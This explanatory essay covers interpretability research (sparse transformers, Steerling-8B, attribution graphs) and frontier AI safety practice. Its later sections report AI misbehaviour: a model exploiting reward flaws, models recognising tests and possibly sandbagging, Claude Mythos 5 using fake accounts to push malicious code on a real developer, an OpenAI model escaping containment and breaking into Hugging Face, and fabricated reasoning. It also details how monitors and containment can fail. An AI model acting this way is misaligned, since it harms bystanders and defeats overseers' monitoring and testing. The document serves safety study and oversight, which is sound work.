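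The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. Those who could see the two-fact model's calculation were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, although they would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's predictions.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. People who could see the calculation corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

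The extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Showing the calculation made no significant difference for them, but it again made the other participants worse at correcting the price. The participants were not experts, and the experiments used only one simple kind of model, so doctors or pilots might respond differently.

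Seeing the calculation did help the people who designed the experiments. They knew the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so they knew which apartments would expose its weakness. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box. Caruana's team benefited similarly because they had time to look through their model's curves and ask doctors about the strange ones before anyone used the model on a patient.

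A model's designers and certifiers therefore need access to its full workings, but its users may do better with less detail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the calculation until a user asks for it, warning users about unusual cases, and having them make their own estimate before seeing the model's.

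## Language models built to be interpretable

The readable models described so far each do one narrow job, such as estimating a patient's risk from a table of measurements. A language model has to handle almost any text, and nobody could write its rules on one page. Two recent projects have still tried to make such models interpretable from the start. OpenAI trained small models in which people can trace some behaviours connection by connection, but these models need enormous computing power for what they can do. Guide Labs trained a much larger model that passes part of each prediction through named concepts. It needs little more computing power than an ordinary model, but most of it is built the same way.

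Gao and colleagues, whose survey supplied the test for built-in interpretability, sort the designs into five groups. The first uses operations with a clear mathematical meaning, as additive models do. The second ties a model's internal signals to named concepts. The third keeps different kinds of information separate. For example, the Backpack language model gives each word several fixed vectors for its different senses and adds them up to make a prediction. The fourth divides a network into modules and routes each input to a few of them, and the fifth trains a network so that most of its connections or signals are off. Each design has a drawback, such as lower accuracy, harder training or the need for labelled concepts. OpenAI used the fifth approach, turning off connections, and Guide Labs used the second.

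### Setting most weights to zero

In an ordinary network, almost every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than it has units, so the concepts have to overlap. Researchers at OpenAI tried to discourage this by leaving each unit only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe the results. (This is Leo Gao, not Yutong Gao, who led the survey.)

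They trained transformers to predict Python code. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads some of these numbers and adds to them. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the layers between them work on one token at a time.

After each training step, the program kept the largest weights in each layer's tables and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then reduced the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. The researchers left one table full, which records how likely each token is to follow each other token. This table is easy to understand, and the sparse weights don't need to store the same information.

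To find circuits, the team wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, a program gave every unit an on/off switch and searched for the circuit, the smallest set of units that could still do the task well. Switching a unit off fixed it at its average value, so it could no longer carry information about the input text. When the team removed only the circuit, the model did the task badly.

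The researchers repeated the search in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. On average, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the ordinary model's.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The circuit that closes a quotation in Python has 12 units and nine connections. If the code so far is `print("hello`, the next token should contain a double quotation mark, and if it is `print('hello`, a single one. The circuit works like this:

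1. An early layer produces two signals at the token that opens the quotation. The "quote detector" is positive for either kind of mark. The "quote type" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention layer assigns a share of attention to every earlier token. Token i gets the share wᵢ = e^(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(q·kⱼ), where q comes from the latest token and kᵢ from token i. In this circuit q is practically constant and kᵢ is the quote detector, so nearly all the attention goes to the opening mark.
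3. The layer multiplies each token's quote type by its share and adds up the results. A positive total makes the double mark more likely, and a negative total makes the single mark more likely.

As an invented example, suppose q is 1, and the detector is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at two other tokens. The opening mark's share is then e⁵ / (e⁵ + 2), or about 0.99, so it largely determines the total. If the quote type is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the total is about +0.99 or −0.99.

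An engineer could describe these parts almost as precisely as the comparators in the reactor trip. But the circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network. Closing quotations uses only nine of them, and the others may matter for different tasks. When the researchers checked the circuit's units on the full range of training text, only some kept exactly the same meaning.

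### Predicting failures from the mechanism

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or, for a list inside a list, with two. One would expect it to count the open brackets. Instead it produces a signal at each opening bracket, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. With an invented threshold of 0.15, it would behave like this:

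| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Short simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then produced them. Long lists caused mistakes in the complete model as well as in the extracted circuit. They also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models use a similar method.

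The trip classifier that averages its sensors has the same kind of fault, which tests on typical examples would miss. Here researchers found the fault by reading the mechanism, as a safety engineer would hope to do with an interpretable model.

Tracing three circuits still took the researchers about a day each, even though they had picked ones that looked simple. They only partly understood the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. Their description of the bracket circuit leaves out 59 smaller components, and they doubt that anyone could have traced it without examples of the task.

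That is a serious limitation, because nobody would write a task to find the circuit for a behaviour they didn't know the model had. A reviewer of the spoiler software, by contrast, could find the unrequested test mode by looking for code with no requirement behind it. The circuits for the behaviours that matter most for safety may also be much larger. In a comment on Leo Gao's 2025 Alignment Forum announcement of the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involves far more than a few units.

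### Whether the circuits are real

An extracted circuit might do the task differently from the full model. Fixing the units outside the circuit at their averages is a fairly weak check for this. A stricter check, causal scrubbing, replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant unit with one it takes on other text, and swaps values that supposedly mean the same thing. If the explanation is right, neither change should affect the answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass.

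*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduces the main results on weight-sparse circuits but argues that the circuits do not reflect the model's "true computations". The bracket circuit is less open to this criticism, because it correctly predicted that the complete model would fail on long lists. Successful predictions of this kind are better evidence of faithfulness than a circuit's small size, and researchers could test the other circuits in the same way.

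### Why sparse models cost so much

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Modern AI chips are fast because they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, but only about 60 trillion in its general-purpose circuits. Block multiplication works poorly for sparse models because their few nonzero weights are scattered among zeros. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they think sparse models can never be as efficient as ordinary ones and conclude that training a leading model this way is infeasible.

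Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits, but the team has struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The researchers therefore see sparse models mainly as a way to study ordinary ones. Leo Gao's *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls interpretable training a "downside" that the team accepts because it produces such clean circuits. In one experiment, the team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" to translate between their internal signals. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. This is promising, but a sparse model used this way explains a different model, so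 someone has to check that the two match.

### Turning weights into readable code

A more ambitious goal is to convert a trained network into a program that people can read. The survey describes Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which engineers can sometimes simplify into a short formula, but these networks are slow and perform worse than standard ones as they grow. A tool called Tracr does the reverse, compiling a written program into a transformer's weights. The resulting transformer is easy to interpret, but only because somebody already knew how to write the program.

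In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had the more modest aim of finding a short Python function that describes when a single weight matters. They deleted the weight, found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate functions to describe those places. For one weight, the best function returned "true" whenever the current word was "import" or "from".

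They tested each function by deleting the weight, then restoring it only where the function was true or only where it was false. Restoring the weight where the function was true had to remove at least 75% of the error added by the deletion, and restoring it where the function was false could remove at most 25%. The function also had to be false at least half the time and keep working on ten fresh samples of text.

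In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights had a function that passed reliably. The share was 9.6% in a sparse model that Drori trained on simple stories, 1.5% in that model's ordinary counterpart, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, which is also an ordinary model. The ranking of the four models stayed the same whichever language model wrote the functions, though the percentages varied a good deal.

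Training with few connections seems to make individual weights more understandable, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still had no reliable description. Some of them may have a simple role that these functions can't express, because the functions mostly look at one or two neighbouring tokens and can't represent a condition like "inside an open quotation". Even a successful function describes only when a weight matters, not what it does, so a complete set of them would not fully explain how the model computes its output.

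### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs took a different approach with Steerling-8B, a much larger model with 8 billion adjustable numbers, and constrained only its last stage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model. The paper was written by the model's developers, who have an interest in showing that the design works.

The researchers first needed a list of concepts. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had an existing language model tag each one, which produced about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags and discarded incoherent groups. A language model named the remaining groups. The researchers then merged near-duplicates and had the model rename the merged groups. The final library has 33,732 concepts. They cover subjects from mathematics to medicine, and some describe a passage's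 tone. Another model used the library to label about 11 billion passages of training text.

Most of Steerling is a transformer, which summarises the text at each position as a list of numbers, h. An ordinary language model turns h directly into a score for every token it might write. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has its own fixed list of numbers, which the model multiplies by how strongly it detects that concept. The unnamed concepts are patterns that the model finds for itself, and there are three times as many of them as named ones. The remainder is whatever the concepts miss. The final step only multiplies and adds, so the score for any token splits in the same way. Here is an invented example for the word "goalkeeper":

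| Source | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| "Football" | +3.0 |
| "Penalty shoot-outs" | +1.2 |
| All other named concepts | −0.4 |
| Unnamed concepts | +2.1 |
| Remainder | +0.8 |
| Total | 6.7 |

The contributions add up exactly to the score the model uses, whereas many post-hoc methods only approximate it. In the later stages of training, Guide Labs limited each prediction to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, so a person could conceivably read the whole list.

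Steerling can also show which words in the input affected an answer. The usual way to measure this is to remove a word and see how the output changes, but ordinary models aren't trained on text with gaps, so the change may mean little. Steerling was trained on such text throughout, because it learned to write by filling in blanks. It can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output, although Madsen and colleagues stress that the resemblance doesn't show that those passages caused the output.

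### How much goes through the named concepts

Anyone could split an ordinary model's scores exactly into concepts and a remainder, even with meaningless concepts, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts miss. Interpretability therefore depends on how much of each prediction goes through the concepts and whether their names are right.

Guide Labs randomly dropped parts of the remainder during training to push the model to use its concepts. After the main stages of training, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the size of the contributions, and the remainder for the rest. But that figure includes both named and unnamed concepts. In the "goalkeeper" example, the named concepts contribute 3.8 and the unnamed ones 2.1, which together make up 88% of the total. If the named concepts contributed only 1.0 and the unnamed ones 4.9, the figure would still be 88%, but people could read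 much less of the prediction.

Removing the remainder altogether would have raised the figure to 100%, but the designers kept it because performance fell too much when they tried this in a smaller model. The survey's term for such designs is "hybrid", because they let some information bypass the named concepts in exchange for better performance.

The concept layer also doesn't show how the model detected a concept. It accounts for about 4% of Steerling's adjustable numbers, and nearly all the rest belong to the transformer underneath. If the model wrongly detects "football" in a passage about cricket, a person can see that "football" raised the score for "goalkeeper", but not why the model detected it. Madsen and colleagues describe their idea of interpretability as a "targeted guarantee" about certain questions, not a claim that people can understand the whole model.

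### Whether the names are right

A language model named the concepts, and it could have given a plausible name to a meaningless group of tags, so Guide Labs had people check whether the groups were meaningful. In the first part of the study, nine people saw word lists for 100 concepts. Each list contained words that were unusually common in passages with that concept. They judged that 55% of the lists they rated formed a recognisable concept, 27% were borderline and 17% were incoherent.

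In the second part, eight people rated from 1 to 5 how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less.

The library's names therefore seem about as good as people's, at least for those 34 concepts. But the study tested only whether the names fitted the training text. To test whether they also fitted what the model computes, Guide Labs had a language model judge how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept makes most likely. The average score was 3.77 out of 5, which is a reasonable match, but an engineer tracing a requirement would want to know which concepts scored badly. Leakage is also possible, because by the end of training the model relied entirely on its own concept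 scores and not on the true labels.

Another way to test a concept is to strengthen it and see whether the model writes about it. At first, when the researchers added a concept's numbers to the model's internal signals, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strong the addition. The model had used these concepts to make predictions but had never learned to respond when someone changed them from outside. After special training, it responded much better. Changing the concept directly then scored 1.148 out of 2 on a measure that combines how clearly the concept appears with how well the text reads, compared with 1.156 for asking for the concept in words before that training.

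### What the concept layer costs

The best evidence on how a concept layer affects performance comes from small models. Guide Labs trained two kinds of language model with and without the layer, across about a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made only a small difference to how performance improved with scale, and the difference did not grow. Larger models also detected concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. From these experiments, the researchers predicted that Steerling's error would be 2.61, and the actual error was 2.72. The trends for interpretability were noisier, and the share of each prediction that went through concepts was 87.6%, below the 91.5% expected from the main trend.

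Guide Labs also compared Steerling with other openly available models of about the same size, each of which had 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. These are average scores on two sets of standard tests, one for the basic models and a different one for versions trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Basic version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
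| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs reports that the basic version of Steerling comes within about 10% of the other models' average. The instruction-following version, which is closer to what people would use, is about 26% below it. Some of the gap probably comes from less training rather than from the concept layer, but this comparison can't separate the two. The other models are also several generations behind the leading systems of late 2026.

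The overhead of interpretability can be small or very large, depending on how much of the computation people want to read. Guide Labs added little overhead because it left the transformer unchanged. OpenAI constrained nearly every connection, and its models needed at least a hundred times as much compute. Neither project shows that anyone can make an entire large language model readable with a practical amount of overhead.

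### The five questions

Both designs let engineers answer some questions that they couldn't answer about an ordinary language model:

| Question | OpenAI's sparse models | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| What is each part for? | Known for a few circuits, but not for most weights | Known for the named concepts, if the names are right |
| Which requirement does it serve? | None, beyond predicting code | Engineers could link some requirements to named concepts |
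| What will it do on untested inputs? | Researchers predicted two mistakes from one circuit | The split explains a score only after the model has computed it |
| How can it fail? | Known in part for the circuits people have studied | People can see a wrong concept, but not what caused it |
| Who can check the answers? | Anyone, because OpenAI published the models, circuits and code | Anyone with the model can recompute the split, but people have to judge the names |

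OpenAI's models do best on independent checking. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could examine a published model weight by weight, and Drori, who was not on the original team, raised an objection to the circuits. Nuclear and aviation regulators want the same kind of scrutiny, but before anyone relies on the system.

Steerling comes closer to the traceability that those regulators require. Suppose a hospital wants a model that never recommends a drug dose. Engineers could link that requirement to a concept such as "drug dosage" and suppress it, which makes the words associated with it less likely, and a reviewer could confirm that they had. But the design doesn't prevent the unnamed concepts and the remainder from raising the score of a number followed by "milligrams". With OpenAI's approach, engineers would have to find every circuit that can produce a dose, and so far researchers have traced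 circuits only for choices as simple as which quotation mark to write.

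## How far current frontier models are understood

Developers did not design today's frontier models, the most capable ones available, to be interpretable, so researchers have to study them after training. Researchers can identify many of the concepts a language model represents and trace how it reaches some of its answers. But their methods miss most of what happens inside the model, and companies still decide whether to release a model based mainly on how it behaves.

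### Separating overlapping concepts

At each step, a language model's internal signal is a list of thousands of numbers. Several concepts often share one number. Suppose a tiny model has only two numbers but represents three concepts, each as a pair:

- French text: (1, 0)
- cooking: (−0.5, 0.87)
- football: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number changes with all three concepts, so nobody can interpret it on its own. But if the model usually deals with only one concept at a time, a program can work out which concept is present from the two numbers together.

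A sparse autoencoder does this for a real model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe it as a separate network that researchers attach to a finished model without changing the model's weights. It works like this:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the signal x at one layer.
2. An encoder converts x into a much longer list of strengths, a₁, a₂ and so on, most of which are zero. Each strength belongs to one "feature", which researchers hope will match a single concept.
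3. A decoder tries to rebuild the signal. Each feature has its own fixed list of numbers, f, and the decoder adds these lists together in proportion to their strengths: x̂ = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the features to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …). The first term is the error in the rebuilt signal, and the second is a penalty for using a lot of features.
5. People, or another language model, read the passages where each feature is strongest and give it a name.

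The penalty determines which answer training favours when more than one is possible. In the tiny model, the signal (2, 0) could be French text at strength 2, or French text at strength 3 with cooking and football at strength 1 each, because the three pairs add up to zero. The strengths total 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours the first.

Sparse dictionary learning assumes that only a few concepts are active at once. Where that is wrong, the features it finds may not correspond to anything the model uses. The activations rebuilt from those features also never exactly match the originals, and nobody can interpret the difference.

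### Tracing an answer through a model

Features at one layer show what a model represents there, but not how it uses that information. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They presented their results as attribution graphs, diagrams that show which features influence which others as the model produces a particular answer. A companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on a smaller, 18-layer model.

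To make a graph, the researchers:

1. **Build a replacement.** They train 30 million features to imitate the layers that work on one token at a time. The attention layers stay as they are.
2. **Correct it for one prompt.** They run a prompt through the original model and the replacement, then add "error nodes" that make up the difference between the two.
3. **Measure the connections.** With attention and errors held fixed, one feature's direct contribution to another is its strength multiplied by the weight of the link between them. If a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and the link has weight 0.5, it contributes 2.
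4. **Simplify.** They delete features and links that contribute little to the answer, then group related features by hand.
5. **Test the result.** They change the features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement. The original model could be reaching the same answer in another way.

### From Dallas to Austin

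Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or first identified the state as Texas.

The graph showed that the model used both an intermediate step and a shortcut. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activated a group that makes the model name a capital city. The "Texas" and "name a capital" features together activated "say Austin". The shortcut was a weaker, direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

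Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped the features before they tested them. These were the main results:

| Change to the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Name a capital" weakens, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "name a capital" | The model answers with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

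The California test is the most convincing. Deleting a feature might change an answer by damaging the model, but damage would be unlikely to produce the correct capital of a different state. The researchers found the California features by tracing a matching sentence about Oakland.

This is good evidence of mechanism in a model that people used, unlike OpenAI's sparse models. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes. But each graph explains only one answer to one prompt. One of the "Texas" features responds to text about Texan law and government, which made no difference here but might matter a great deal in another sentence.

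### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published were successes, and even these captured only "a small fraction" of the model's mechanisms, a fraction they did not quantify.

Attention is one large omission from the graphs. They take it as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to "Dallas" and not to some other word. Attention was the central part of the explanation for the circuit that closes quotation marks.

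A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, and when researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They found planned words in about half the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the features may not have captured the plan.

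Weak connections can also change a model's answer. The researchers studied a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features for the scoring flaws contributed only weakly to this answer, and ordinary cooking features contributed more. But when the researchers suppressed the weak features, the answer changed to "vegetables". A reviewer who followed only the strongest links would have missed this cause.

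A clean inspection should therefore reassure people only slightly. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the inspection would catch a quarter of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 7.7%. If it could catch 99% of dangerous models, the same result would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise write that in a safety case, a failure to find problems would support only "a very modest update" towards thinking the model safe.

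### Simple probes and narrower aims

Also in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders. The team wanted to detect users' requests with harmful intent from a model's internal signals. It compared detectors built from autoencoder features with a much simpler tool, a linear probe, which calculates

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x values are the model's raw internal numbers, and the weights come from training on requests that people labelled harmful or harmless. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request it had not been trained on. The autoencoder detectors did worse, especially on those unfamiliar requests, apparently because the autoencoder had discarded some of the information the probe used. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

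This result is evidence against using autoencoders to detect a known danger. They may still help find dangers nobody has thought of, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of something people already know to look for. Lindsey and colleagues expect that guessing what a model is doing will often be harder than testing the guess. A probe also doesn't show how the model works.

In December 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, and his colleagues argued for a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers choose a specific safety problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it helps, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Zhang and colleagues' survey of more than 200 papers has a similar emphasis, describing methods for finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour and then adjusting them. Such work is probably the quicker way to make products safer,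 but its success would not show what most of a model's parts are for.

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the more ambitious goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. With that year about to begin, Anthropic has not shown that interpretability can do this. A reliable detector would have removed much of the doubt in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

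It may also be hard to tell when Anthropic has reached the goal. To say that a tool finds most problems, researchers need to know how many there are. They know this only when they plant the problems themselves, and planted problems may be easier to find than accidental ones.

### Interpretability in release decisions

Companies now report some interpretability results in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript from a set of automated behaviour tests. A judge then scored how far the model's internal signals showed that it was treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that this recognition had shaped a substantive choice.

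*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Testers who read only the model's output would have missed some of these cases, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

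Anthropic released the model and continued to rate the risk from misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions) as low. There is little public evidence that an interpretability result has ever stopped a frontier release. Incidents have had more influence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of what models had done during cybersecurity tests.

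It is also unclear what result would have prevented the release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low, but he calls Anthropic's risk assessments "a function of vibes". On biological weapons, he asks the company to state what score would have crossed its threshold. An aircraft maker, by contrast, knows before starting work which objectives its software must meet.

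### Models that recognise tests

Most of the evidence about frontier models comes from behavioural tests, and relying on it means assuming that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model that recognises a test could mislead the testers by doing badly on purpose when they measure dangerous abilities, or by acting more safely than it would elsewhere.

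Models now very often recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 for misaligned behaviour. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in such a test in 96% of cases. This figure is much higher than Anthropic's 43% partly because it measures something weaker. A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving any differently.

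Even so, a hypothetical worst case shows how misleading the tests could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 96% of tests. It will misbehave in only 0.04% of tests. If testers run 1,000 tests, there is a 67% chance that they will see no misbehaviour. Using the 3/n rule, they would then conclude with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves no more than 0.3% of the time, when the true rate is more than three times as high. Running more tests would bring their estimate closer to 0.04%, not to the 1% rate in real use.

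Testers of a language model need a simulation that the model can't distinguish from real work, and building one gets harder as models improve. A realistic simulator is enough for testing a nuclear reactor's trip system, because the system responds the same way to a simulated pressure surge as to a real one.

Models also sometimes wrongly treat real people as part of a simulation. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer, unconnected with the test, to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.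 The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Newer models behaved better in AISI's tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training or better recognition of tests could explain the improvement. Either would produce the same good results, so more tests of the same kind can't settle the question.

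Interpretability might help show whether a model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers can suppress the internal signals that accompany this recognition and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The experiment depends on finding all the relevant signals, but it is the kind of measurement that cheema wanted for Mythos 5.2.

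### The laboratories' safety cases

Anthropic's August risk report already resembles a safety case. It divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, with evidence for each. One claim is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the models in question, and tests of the finished models.

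Reviewers can examine each step of such an argument separately, which is an advantage. But the support from earlier models rests on their track record, and Littlewood and Strigini showed that a short track record can establish little. Anthropic also accepts that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make earlier models a poor guide to later ones.

OpenAI took up the idea after one of its research models escaped its isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as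 those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation from the internet | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Tests of its behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring |
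| Public use | Outside people and organisations use it | More tests, automatic filters and investigation of misuse |

According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an OpenAI model must pass a safety review of both the model and its protections before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. An internal advisory group can examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

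During research, OpenAI relies on containment because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. It has its strongest models continually try to break out so that engineers can find the gaps. A central control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but somebody has to notice the problem and give the order. On 20 September, a model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job.

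Before its staff can use a model for real work, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays records of earlier coding work to see what the new model would do. Finally, it tests how easy the model is to monitor. For example, a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't.

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence about its computation, but not a record of it. In one case Lindsey and colleagues traced, Claude 3.5 Haiku started from the answer it was meant to reach and invented an intermediate result that would lead there, though its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation. UK AISI also reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

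Like the monitors and backups that engineers place around trained components in aircraft, these protections don't require anyone to know how the model works. But an engineer could check the taxiway monitor's formula by hand, whereas a company that monitors an AI agent typically uses another frontier model, which nobody fully understands either.

The layers may also fail together, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. An action subtle enough to get past one AI monitor is probably more likely than the average action to get past the next.

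### What outsiders can check

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of Anthropic's evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions. METR (2026) separately assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research. For that assessment, it had access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could edit the published summary.

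Outside access to frontier models is improving. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce have begun to assess the company's models and safeguards in a secure environment on site, under rules about conflicts of interest and disputes. This is closer to the scrutiny at Sizewell B, although the regulator there could refuse to let the software operate.

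Outsiders can also trace models with the software that Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), but only if the models' weights are public. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private, so an independent researcher can't use the software to check a claim about Mythos 5.2.

### The five questions for a frontier model

Level A flight software and a frontier model compare as follows:

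| Question | Level A flight software | Frontier model in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is each part for? | Engineers can give a purpose for every piece of code | Researchers can name many features and trace some answers, but cannot explain most of the computation |
| Which requirement does it serve? | Documents link each requirement to code and tests, and back | Developers state requirements for the whole model, but cannot link them to particular weights |
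| What will it do on untested inputs? | Engineers can work it out from the code, and may prove some of it | Developers extrapolate from tests, which the model may recognise |
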